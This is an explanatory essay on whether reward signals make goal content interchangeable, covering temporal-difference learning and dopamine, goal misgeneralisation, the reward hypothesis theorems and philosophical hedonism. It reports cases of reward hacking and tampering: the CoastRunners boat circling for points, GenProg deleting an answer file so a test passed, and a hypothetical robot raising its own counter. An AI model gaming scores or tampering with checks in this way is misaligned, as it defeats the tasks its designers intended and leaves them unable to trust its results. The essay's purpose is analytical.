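# Whether the content of goals matters when reward signals drive agents

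## Reward signals, goals and the question between them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a chess program, a robot arm or a language model, by using a numerical score to gradually change its behaviour. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to find out by trial which actions score well. Animals learn partly in a similar way, and the brain chemical dopamine carries one of the signals that drive their learning. This similarity can suggest a deflationary view of goals, in which whatever an agent seems to pursue, such as food or checkmate, is only a means of getting the signal, and any other means would do equally well.

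Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Agents act as they do because of a reward signal.
2. A trainer, or evolution, can tie that signal to any goal whatever.
3. So the content of a goal (what the goal is about) is interchangeable.

The premises have some support. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, point out that animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. They also note that a light or a sound with no value of its own starts to work as a reward once it has preceded food often enough. Money is a human example of such a learned reward. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, report that money and food go with similar choices and similar dopamine responses, which fits the idea that the brain puts all rewards on a single scale of value. Engineers also have a version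 of the second premise, the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by a goal can be described as maximising one running total of reward.

The trouble lies in the phrases "because of", "tie" and "interchangeable", and it takes some vocabulary to see it.

### A robot and its counter

Suppose a firm trains a robot to deliver parcels. In training, the customer always waits at the front door, beside a doormat. A sensor under the mat adds one to a counter whenever something heavy lands on the mat, and the training program reads the counter. The counter is in a locked box.

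The **reward signal** is the number the robot receives at each moment, which is usually zero and is one each time the counter clicks. The **reward function** is the rule that determines how much reward each event produces, in this case one point per heavy object on the mat. The firm had the customer in mind, but the rule only covers weight on the mat, so neither the function nor the signal refers to customers.

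A **policy** is the learned rule by which the robot chooses its actions. The **value** of a situation is the total reward the robot can expect from then on if it follows its policy. Standing at the garden gate with a parcel brings no reward but has a high value, because the mat is a few paces away.

People use the word "goal" both for what a designer wants and for what an agent pursues. Here, a **goal** is a state of affairs that the agent represents and steers towards, adjusting its actions when circumstances change. A high score does not prove that an agent has a goal in this sense. A delivery robot that had learned only to walk forty paces and open its gripper would score perfectly on a street where every garden path is forty paces long, but it would drop parcels in the wrong place on paths of any other length.

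### The prediction error

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate values and correct the estimates when outcomes differ from them. In Diederen and Fletcher's example, someone expects £10 and receives £16, so the error is £6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the person adds half of the error to the next estimate, which becomes £13. If the next payment is also £16, the error falls to £3. Learning stops once the estimates match the payments.

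That version treats each payment as a separate event and leaves out time. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, compares estimates from one moment to the next, so that the agent does not have to wait for the end of the game to find out whether a move was any good. Its error, the **reward prediction error**, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

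Here s is the agent's situation, s′ is its situation one moment later, and r is the reward it receives in between. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's estimates of the total reward still to come from each situation. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The result, δ (delta), is positive when things turn out better than the agent estimated and negative when they turn out worse. A positive δ raises V(s) and, in methods that learn a policy from the same error, makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it took in s.

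For example, a monkey might get a drop of juice worth r = 1, with no more juice to follow, so V(s′) = 0 whatever happens.

| What happens | r | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drop arrives that the monkey did not expect | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| A drop arrives that the monkey fully expected | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| An expected drop fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Schultz and colleagues described the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys: a burst, no response, and a dip below the resting rate.

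If a light announces the juice but nothing announces the light, the formula puts the +1 at the light, ignoring the discount. This is because the expected total jumps from 0 to 1 when the light appears, before any juice has arrived.

The phrase "the reward signal" could refer to the reward r or the prediction error δ, so anyone who holds that agents act only for the signal has to specify which one. A monkey whose juice always comes exactly on schedule collects plenty of r and hardly any δ. An agent that pursued δ for its own sake would want surprises and would do well to keep its expectations low. Standard reinforcement learning instead trains agents to increase total r over time, using δ to make corrections.

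An old finding about rats, known as blocking, suggests that what a reward teaches depends on what the animal already expects. A rat first learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the light and a sound together before the food. Schultz and colleagues report that the rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound precedes the food just as reliably in these later trials. On the prediction-error account, the rat already expects the food when it sees the light, so there is no error to learn from. A rat without the earlier training would have learned something different from the same sound and food.

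### Where the comparison with dopamine came from

The link between these equations and the brain dates from the 1990s. In *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast errors in the brain's predictions of future reward. Montague later recalled in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society article that the paper was rejected seven times before publication. The better-known paper with Schultz, published a year later, compared the monkey recordings with temporal-difference learning.

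Neither paper equated dopamine with reward. Montague and colleagues wrote that the neurons do not simply code the timing and size of a reward. The bursts look like δ in the formula. The brain probably has no single signal that corresponds to r, which is better understood as shorthand for the work of many systems that assess food, drink, company and so on.

Dopamine is also distinct from pleasure. Diederen and Fletcher trace its association with "happiness" to its role in anticipating and approaching rewards, and they discuss evidence that it also signals prediction errors unrelated to reward. Steven Byrnes, in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, relays the finding that animals without dopamine in the forebrain stop looking for food and eventually starve, but still eat food placed in their mouths. He also lists facts that fit the simple theory badly. Some dopamine neurons seem to fire at unpleasant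 events. And as an animal learns that a light means juice, the dopamine burst at the light grows faster than the burst at the juice fades, although the two should change at the same rate as he reads the theory. In January 2023 Byrnes added a warning that the post has important errors, mostly in how it maps the theory onto brain anatomy, so his anatomical proposals deserve less trust than the experiments he reports.

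Schultz and colleagues described bursts that do not distinguish a morsel of apple from a sip of juice. They reasoned that an agent learning from this signal alone might come to approach food when it is thirsty, so they expected other parts of the brain to keep track of the kind of reward. This is nearly the opposite of the deflationary conclusion that the result seems at first to support. A single scale of value is enough for choosing between apple and juice once each has been assigned a value, but it holds no information about which of them quenches thirst.

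### One score, three goals

Suppose the firm trains three copies of the robot and each ends up with a different goal. The first aims to deliver the parcel to the person. The second aims to drop anything heavy on the doormat. The third aims to make the counter go up, and has learned that weight on the mat does this. As long as the customer stands by the mat, the parcel is the only thing to carry and the box stays locked, all three put the parcel in the same place. They get identical scores, and more training of the same kind would not separate them.

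| The robot's goal | In training | The doormat is now at the neighbour's door | The mat is back, but the counter is within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel to the person | Parcel on the mat, +1 | Parcel goes to the customer, no reward | Parcel goes to the customer, +1 |
| Drop anything on the doormat | Parcel on the mat, +1 | Parcel goes to the neighbour's mat, +1 | Parcel goes on the mat, +1 |
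| Make the counter go up | Parcel on the mat, +1 | Parcel goes to the neighbour's mat, +1 | Robot works the counter by hand, as many points as it likes, no delivery |

Moving the mat identifies the robot that cares about the customer, because that robot loses its reward, but it doesn't distinguish the other two. Unlocking the box identifies the robot that cares about the counter, but the other two still look alike. The firm could distinguish those two without moving the mat by leaving a brick on the path, nearer than the parcel. A test can only distinguish goals that lead to different actions during the test, which is easy to forget when a model passes.

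The trained robot that puts its parcel on the neighbour's mat shows **goal misgeneralisation**. It has learned a goal that earned full reward in training but leads it to act differently in a new situation than the intended goal would.

### Hacking, tampering, wireheading, seeking

Writers on AI often run four further terms together.

**Reward hacking** means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, whether or not the agent thinks about reward. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the agent learned to loop through three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. It earned those points under the game's rules, without tampering with the scoring system.

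**Reward tampering** is changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. One test used with GenProg, a program that fixes bugs by simulated evolution, compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. Random variation produced the deletion and selection kept it, so GenProg didn't need to understand what a test was.

**Wireheading** is obtaining the reward signal directly, without the event it normally marks. In the classic case, a rat presses a bar to stimulate its own brain through an implanted electrode. Schultz and colleagues note that rats often prefer this to food and sex. Wireheading and tampering overlap, but either can occur alone. The rat is wireheading but hasn't tampered with anything, since the experimenter implanted the electrode. A parcel robot that rewired its counter to give ten points per parcel would be tampering,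 but not wireheading, because it would still have to deliver parcels to earn points.

**Reward-seeking** concerns an agent's reasons for acting. A reward-seeking agent represents its grader (the person, program or model that scores its output) or the reward process, and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. For example, a chatbot might write long answers because it believes its grader prefers them, and switch to short ones if that belief changed. Such an agent might never hack anything. If its grader is hard to fool, it may behave exactly as its designers wanted, so reward-seeking is hard to detect from outside.

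### What "matters" could mean

Whether the content of goals matters is really three questions, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others.

The question of **aim** is whether the agent pursues the signal or the thing the signal was attached to. The words "because of" in the first premise obscure this question. All three robots act as they do because of the counter, in the sense that its clicks shaped their policies, but only one of them pursues clicks. A history of reward explains how an agent came to have a goal but doesn't settle what the goal is about.

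Another question, about **determination**, is whether the reward settles which goal the agent learns. In the second premise, a trainer ties the signal to a goal, but a trainer can only tie it to an event, such as weight on a mat. In the example, three goals fit that event equally well, so something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. It could be what the agent learned earlier, as with the rat and the sound, or which rule is easiest for that kind of learner to pick up.

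The last question is about **consequences**, namely whether the difference affects what the agent does and therefore what happens to everyone else. Here the deflationary conclusion fails even if we grant that every agent wants only its signal. Suppose two robots care only about their counters, but parcels raise one counter and bricks raise the other. The robots' motives are alike, yet one customer gets her shoes and the other gets bricks. The firm may have been free to choose either arrangement before training, but it could hardly be indifferent between them.

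But the example depends on the boxes being locked. If both robots could work their counters by hand, each would stand at its counter and move no parcels or bricks, so the contrast would disappear. When agents aim at the signal and can reach it, what the designer attached it to no longer affects what they do. How far the deflationary argument holds therefore depends on how many real agents, animal or artificial, are like this.

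## Which goals a reward function can express

The second premise of the deflationary argument was that a trainer can tie a reward signal to any goal. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton proposed the engineers' version of this premise, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. His wording covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

The hypothesis is plainly true when the goal is for an agent to follow one exact policy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give it a reward of +1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But then she has to know the right action for every situation in advance, which leaves the agent little to discover.

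Some of the hypothesis's appeal may come from an ambiguity in the word "goal". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook uses the word both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator. All reinforcement learners have the same goal in the first sense by definition, and it is easy to assume from this that their goals in the second sense don't matter.

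### What reward might be enough for

Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes the bolder proposal that intelligence itself, including perception, language and planning, can arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. The paper distinguishes this claim, which is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing any one goal, from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals.

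"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and eventually build a corporation. Many other rewards would call for similar abilities, so the paper suggests that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. This is a conjecture, and the paper offers no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need.

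Even if goals are roughly interchangeable as a means of producing intelligence, they still determine what the intelligence is used for. Everything the pebble agent builds serves to collect pebbles. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing itself, also received +1, but for winning a game. The number is the same for both agents, but the reward function specifies what earns it.

### A goal that no step-by-step reward picks out

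*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered several precise meanings. In the simplest, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more reward than every unacceptable one. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step alone, and proved that in some environments no such reward function can express certain tasks.

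A small case shows why. A car drives alternately on two roads, equally often on each whatever it does, and on each road it can keep left or keep right. Its designer doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side on both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right on the first road, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards on the second. Always keeping left has to earn more than keeping left on the first road and right on the second:

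L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, so L₂ > R₂

Always keeping right has to earn more than keeping right on the first road and left on the second:

R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, so R₂ > L₂

The two conclusions contradict each other, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it changes the weight of each road by the same amount for every policy.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition for a set of policies to be exactly the best ones under some Markov reward. Each situation must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to those lists and no others. The designer of the car needs the list for the second road to depend on what happened on the first, which this condition doesn't allow. Nor can a Markov reward make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy. All three actions would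 have to be on the list, so a policy that always plays rock would also be best.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and checked which sets a reward could express. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets could not be expressed, and more failed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But random sets are not much like the tasks people set, so an engineer can learn little from the exact proportions.

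The car example also has an easy fix. If the description of the car's situation includes the side it last drove on, the designer can give a reward of +1 for using that side again. The example therefore shows that a reward without memory cannot express the task, but it does not show that a single number is too little.

### Five conditions on a preference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference over histories, where a history is a record of everything the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

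1. **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a given chance of A and otherwise C is better than the same chance of B and otherwise C.
4. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
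5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that some utility function u assigns a number to each history so that better gambles have higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that this already yields a reward of a sort, because a designer could pay the agent at each step for however much that step raised u. But she might have to remember the whole history to work out the payment. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory, because it lets her build up the utility one step at a time:

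u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and r(t) and γ(t) are the reward and discount factor for that first step.

The designer's preferences for the car violate the fifth axiom. She wants the car to keep to the same side on the second road as on the first, so her preference between left and right on the second road reverses depending on which side it kept to on the first. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it.

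Some goals that people take seriously also break the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe that completeness excludes anyone who thinks happiness and justice sometimes can't be compared. A Markov reward can also fail to capture an aversion to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that its total is always 1. Its best action then depends on the first amount, which a Markov reward ignores unless the designer adds that amount to the description of the situation.

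### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Many reward functions also have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doubles every total, so the best policy stays the best. Other changes can alter which policy is best.

Suppose a walker starts in a valley and climbs to a hut. From the hut she can go on to the summit, where the walk ends, or back down to the valley. Reaching the summit gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and walking back and forth between the valley and the hut forever is worth 0.

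A designer might want to encourage her along the way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing the best policy, a method known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for situations where the task ends. For each move from s to s′, she then adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, the hut has a potential of 5 and the other two places have 0. The last column shows a cruder scheme that gives the same bonus for arriving at the hut but subtracts nothing for leaving it.

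| | Original reward | With shaping | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley to hut | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hut to summit | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| Hut to valley | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Total for going straight up | 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5 |
| Total for going back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | about 23.7 |

With shaping, when the walker leaves the hut she loses the reward she gained by arriving, adjusted for the discount. Over a whole walk, the shaping rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which no policy can change. With the cruder scheme, she does best by never reaching the summit, much like the boat that circled in CoastRunners. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give a human example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. Unless getting slower also counts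 against her, she does best by slowing down and speeding up again indefinitely.

Even adding the same amount to every reward can change the best policy. If the reward for each step of the original walk were 2 higher, wandering forever would be worth 20, compared with 12.8 for going straight up.

This limits inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an agent's behaviour. Abel and colleagues note that its methods often narrow a reward down only to a class of equivalent ones. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

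More information narrows the class. Bowling and colleagues prove that a full set of preferences over histories and gambles fixes the reward up to a positive scale factor. Shaping is consistent with this result because it changes preferences between unfinished walks. Under the original reward, a walk that stops at the hut is worth the same as one that never leaves the valley, and with shaping it is worth 4.5 more. An observer could discover this difference by asking the walker to compare the two unfinished walks, but not by only watching her climb to the summit.

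### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho suggest thinking about these results using ideas from the study of language. They treat reward as syntax, a form of expression, whose meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Two reward functions that rank all policies alike mean the same thing, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. Abel and Ho describe shaping as a change of form that preserves meaning, though in that case they take the meaning to be the best behaviour rather than a preference over all policies.

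I think the deflationary argument is right that the reward numbers are interchangeable, within limits, because they are notation. Replacing pebbles with parcels is a different kind of change because it alters which policies are best.

The choice of notation can still matter in practice. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Nearly the same behaviour satisfies both, but it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

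Their article misstates the 2021 theorem as applying to every finite environment. The original theorem is that some environments have a task that no Markov reward can express. The stronger version is false because in an environment with only one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable actions by rewarding those actions equally and no others.

A more serious difficulty is that a preference over policies depends on the environment, as it did for the parcel robots when the doormat moved. Abel and colleagues found that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. Bowling and colleagues partly avoid this by defining goals over histories, without reference to any particular environment.

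**Goal-conditioned learning** makes the separation between the number and the content explicit. An ordinary policy chooses an action from the situation alone, but a goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal g as an input. The training program computes the reward by comparing the outcome with g, for example

r(s, g) = 1 if s matches g, and 0 otherwise

A robot arm might receive the goal "red cup on the top shelf" in one attempt and "blue cup in the sink" in the next. The reward for success is 1 both times, but the arm has to do different things to get it. If the arm was supposed to put the cup on the shelf but left it in the sink, the training program can reuse the attempt by relabeling it as a success at putting the cup in the sink. Mathematically, this is still an ordinary reward function, with the goal g as part of the situation, but the designer can change the goal without changing the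 scale of reward or retraining the arm.

### One number or several

Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighting cannot select some of the compromises people want. Suppose a self-driving taxi can drive in three ways. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a compromise scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always scores 4 overall and one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise.

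But a single-number reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer could reward the taxi with the lower of its two scores at the end of the trip, and the compromise would then get 4 and the alternatives 0. So this example is evidence against weighted sums, but not against single-number rewards in general.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", which violate continuity. However large the weight on safety, a faster trip will still be worth a small enough chance of an accident.

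Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose the taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A earns 5 and uses 10 units, and plan B earns 8 but uses 14, so A is better because B breaks the limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with plan C, which earns nothing and uses 2 units, the mixture with A earns 2.5 and uses 6 units, and the mixture with B earns 4 and uses 8. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with B is better and the preference has reversed.

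Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and answer that such objectives fall outside what they mean by goals and purposes. They are consistent, but they settle the matter by definition, and a fleet manager with a monthly energy budget still seems to know what she wants.

A reward made of several numbers can express more than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, except in degenerate cases, such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Two numbers are enough for the car on its two roads, even without memory. One score could gain 1 for keeping left on the first road and lose 1 for keeping left on the second, and the other score could do the reverse. If the designer requires both totals to be at least zero after one drive on each road, only the consistent policies pass.

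Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives separate scores for safety and speed can learn about both and adjust quickly when their importance changes, whereas an agent that has only received the combined number can't tell how much of it came from safety. This argument holds even when a single number expresses the current goal perfectly. Schultz and colleagues raised a similar concern about dopamine bursts that do not distinguish apple from juice.

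### The agent that the theorems assume

Abel and colleagues present their problem as a story in which a designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a learner, Bob. They assume that Bob maximises reward and explicitly leave his learning process for later work. Alice can use their results to determine whether any Markov reward makes her acceptable policies the best ones, and their efficient algorithm finds such a reward when one exists.

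They also trained a simple learner on a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. With a reward built from two acceptable policies, both very cautious, it soon learned to follow one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. In both cases they measured how closely the learner's actions matched an acceptable policy, not what it represented or steered towards.

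In a larger agent, the goal expressed by the reward function can differ from the goal the agent learns, as it did in the parcel robots. Alice can't use a theorem about the reward function to determine which goal Bob has learned, because the function is the same whichever it is.

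## Do people want the reward or the thing that brings it?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about what people are really after, with pleasure in the place of the reward signal.

**Psychological hedonism** is the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Jeremy Bentham, who seems to have held this view, called pleasure and pain the "two sovereign masters" of mankind. The word "ultimately" leaves room for other desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, thinks the best one is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. Her desire to go to Main Street is **instrumental**, because she has it only as a means to something else she wants. A desire for something as an end in itself is **ultimate**. According to the hedonist, her desire for espresso is also instrumental,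 because she wants it only for pleasure or to avoid pain.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln argues that everyone acts from self-interest, then stops to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion objects, Lincoln replies that he would have had no peace of mind otherwise. He may well have been right about that, but it leaves open whether peace of mind was his goal.

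### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the classic objection to hedonism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of getting something depends on already wanting it. Coming second pleases a runner who hoped to finish in the top three but disappoints one who cared only about winning.

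As a general rule this is too strong, since people also enjoy things they had no prior wish for, such as the smell of a bakery they didn't know was there. But even where the rule holds, hedonism survives. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out in 1998 that Butler's observation fits either of two causal chains:

- desire for food → eating → pleasure
- desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

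To rule out the second chain, Butler would have to show that the desire for food is ultimate, which the hedonist denies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his point works better against a common argument *for* hedonism. Getting what we want often brings pleasure, but this is no evidence that we wanted it for the pleasure. Lincoln's peace of mind could have been a by-product of wanting the piglets to live.

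People make a similar mistake with the word "satisfaction". Everyone tries to satisfy their desires, in the sense of getting what they want, but this doesn't mean that everyone wants a feeling of satisfaction. Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. He could arrange the party in his will, and it would satisfy his desire even though he would no longer be alive to enjoy it.

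### The hedonist's answer from learning

The hedonist can ask where these desires came from. Perhaps a child learns to care about others because adults reward her for it. In 1964 Michael Slote found some support for this in the behaviourist psychology of the time, which derived all other motives from a few unlearned drives such as hunger and thirst. In this theory, a learned motive dies out if the rewards stop. Slote took this as a reason to think that learned motives are only ever means to the original rewards, though he put the conclusion cautiously and later seems to have given it up.

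Some helping may not depend on learning of this kind. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room without prompting or reward to pick up a clothespin that an experimenter has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that adults may have rewarded the children for helping before.

Suppose, though, that Slote's psychology was right and learned motives do die out without reward. It still wouldn't follow that they are instrumental. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates two views that both predict this:

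- **Inferential hedonism:** a person wants something other than pleasure only because she believes that getting it will bring her pleasure.
- **Reinforcement hedonism:** a person can want something for its own sake, but the desire lasts only because it is in fact associated with pleasure, whatever she believes about the association.

Suppose a mother wants her sick son to recover, and she could take a pill that would make her forget he was still ill and feel exactly as happy as his recovery would. Inferential hedonism implies that the pill would serve her just as well as his recovery. Reinforcement hedonism allows her to refuse the pill, because she wants the recovery itself.

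Garson accepts the second view and rejects the first. He cites experiments in which Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it sick some hours later. The rat went for the sugar water again at the next opportunity, and lost interest only after tasting the drink and feeling ill. Garson interprets this as the bad feeling changing the rat's goal without having been part of that goal. But he concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain the result, for example by saying that the rat expected to enjoy the drink until it tasted it.

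Garson's case against inferential hedonism therefore rests on an evolutionary argument from Sober and Wilson. A parent who directly wants her child to do well is a more reliable carer than one who wants pleasure and must also believe that childcare will bring it, because that belief could fail. Stephen Stich replies that the belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could shift it, in which case the two parents would behave alike. Garson answers that the belief is still one more thing that can go wrong. Stich, Doris and Preston-Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, find neither side's evolutionary arguments convincing and put more hope in social psychology, which they think has made progress without resolving the debate.

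Reinforcement hedonism has its own difficulties. Garson claims that only pleasure sustains ultimate desires, so he has to explain how a monk can have a lifelong desire for sex that is never satisfied. He says the monk enjoys imagining it. This explanation makes the view hard to refute, but Garson accepts that it would be undermined by a finding that pleasure and the strengthening of desires are separate effects of a common cause.

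### The cause of a desire and its object

William James compared desires to a steamship, which burns coal throughout its voyage but doesn't travel in order to burn it. The **cause** of a desire is whatever produced and sustains it, while its **object** is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. Thirst may exist because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but a thirsty person wants water.

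The deflationary argument goes wrong at this point. To get from its first premise to its conclusion, it needs an unstated step:

1. Agents act as they do because of a reward signal.
2. *So what they ultimately want is the signal, and they want other things only as means to it.*

The first line is about what causes a desire and the second is about what the desire is for, so the second doesn't follow from the first. Without the second line, the premise that a trainer can tie the reward signal to any goal shows only that a different history would have produced a different desire. A pianist might have fallen in love with the cello if her parents had owned one, but that doesn't mean she would now trade her piano for a cello.

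The second line may still be true, since some agents may want the signal itself, but showing that they do takes separate evidence. And if reinforcement hedonism is correct, the deflationary argument is partly right, because the pianist's love of the piano would eventually fade if playing stopped giving her any pleasure, even though pleasure was never what she loved.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz classify desires separately by what they are for and where they come from. They count a desire for another person's welfare as altruistic even if it was learned through reward, but they call it "non-classical" because reward learning evolved to benefit the learner.

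### Morillo and Schroeder on the reward system

Carolyn Morillo defended the missing step in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990). She argued, mainly from research on rats, that the brain's reward centre, which drives motivation, is also its pleasure centre. According to her theory, we ultimately desire only internal "reward events", and we desire them because they are intrinsically satisfying. Food, praise and the welfare of one's children would matter to us only because they set off such events. She admitted that the idea was "highly speculative".

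Even if a reward event caused every action, that would not by itself show what people want. Morillo reaches a conclusion about what they want by identifying the event with pleasure. Later experiments on rats weakened this identification by separating wanting a thing from enjoying it, and Timothy Schroeder concluded that the reward centre can set off pleasure indirectly without being the pleasure centre. This doesn't refute hedonism about people. Garson notes that nobody seems to have documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it.

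Schroeder's theory, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), starts from the same brain system but gives it a different role. Desire is connected to action, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder treats the connection to reward as the essential one. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire* summarises the view, to desire something is for it to be the object of the reward system. Roughly as in experimental psychology, a "reward" here is something that causes reinforcement. If a father wants his daughter to be well, his reward system responds to her being well as a reward, which shapes what he later does and wants. He will usually also act on the desire and feel pleased when she recovers, but neither is part of what the desire is.

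Warren Quinn imagined a man with an urge to turn on every radio he comes across, for no further reason. If desiring something were just being disposed to bring it about, this man would desire radios to be on, which seems wrong. One advantage of Schroeder's theory is that he needn't desire this, because being disposed to turn radios on doesn't by itself make their being on a reward for him.

Morillo and Schroeder agree that the reward system is central to motivation, so evidence of its importance doesn't favor either view. Morillo thinks people want the system's activity, while Schroeder thinks this activity is part of what it is to want something. On his theory, every desire has an object, because the reward system has to treat *something* as a reward. A person could presumably still desire the activity itself, but this would be one desire among others and would need its own explanation.

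Schroeder's theory depends on a particular reading of the neuroscience, and the reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recommends being very skeptical of that kind of reading. The theory also seems to give drug-induced cravings the same status as a father's love for his daughter, because the reward system alone doesn't distinguish them.

### One economy of reward

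The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) accepts that addictions and ordinary goals work by the same mechanism. He argues that all motives compete in a single economy of reward, and only their timing separates an addiction from a goal. He calls an addictive motive a "hijacker" if the person prefers it only temporarily, and he defines a goal as an objective that survives such temporary preferences. *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* is his response, in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, to an article on proxy failure, where pursuing a stand-in for a goal defeats the goal.

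Ainslie's explanation relies partly on hyperbolic discounting, in which people overvalue rewards that come soon. In a simple version, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose a student can go drinking in 10 days, which is worth 50 to him, or stay sober and pass an exam three days later, which is worth 100.

| | Drinking | Exam | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
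| Ten days before the drinking | 50 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.5 | 100 ÷ 14 ≈ 7.1 | The exam |
| On the night itself | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | Drinking |

With the constant discount factor used in standard reinforcement learning, the passage of time alone couldn't reverse his preference.

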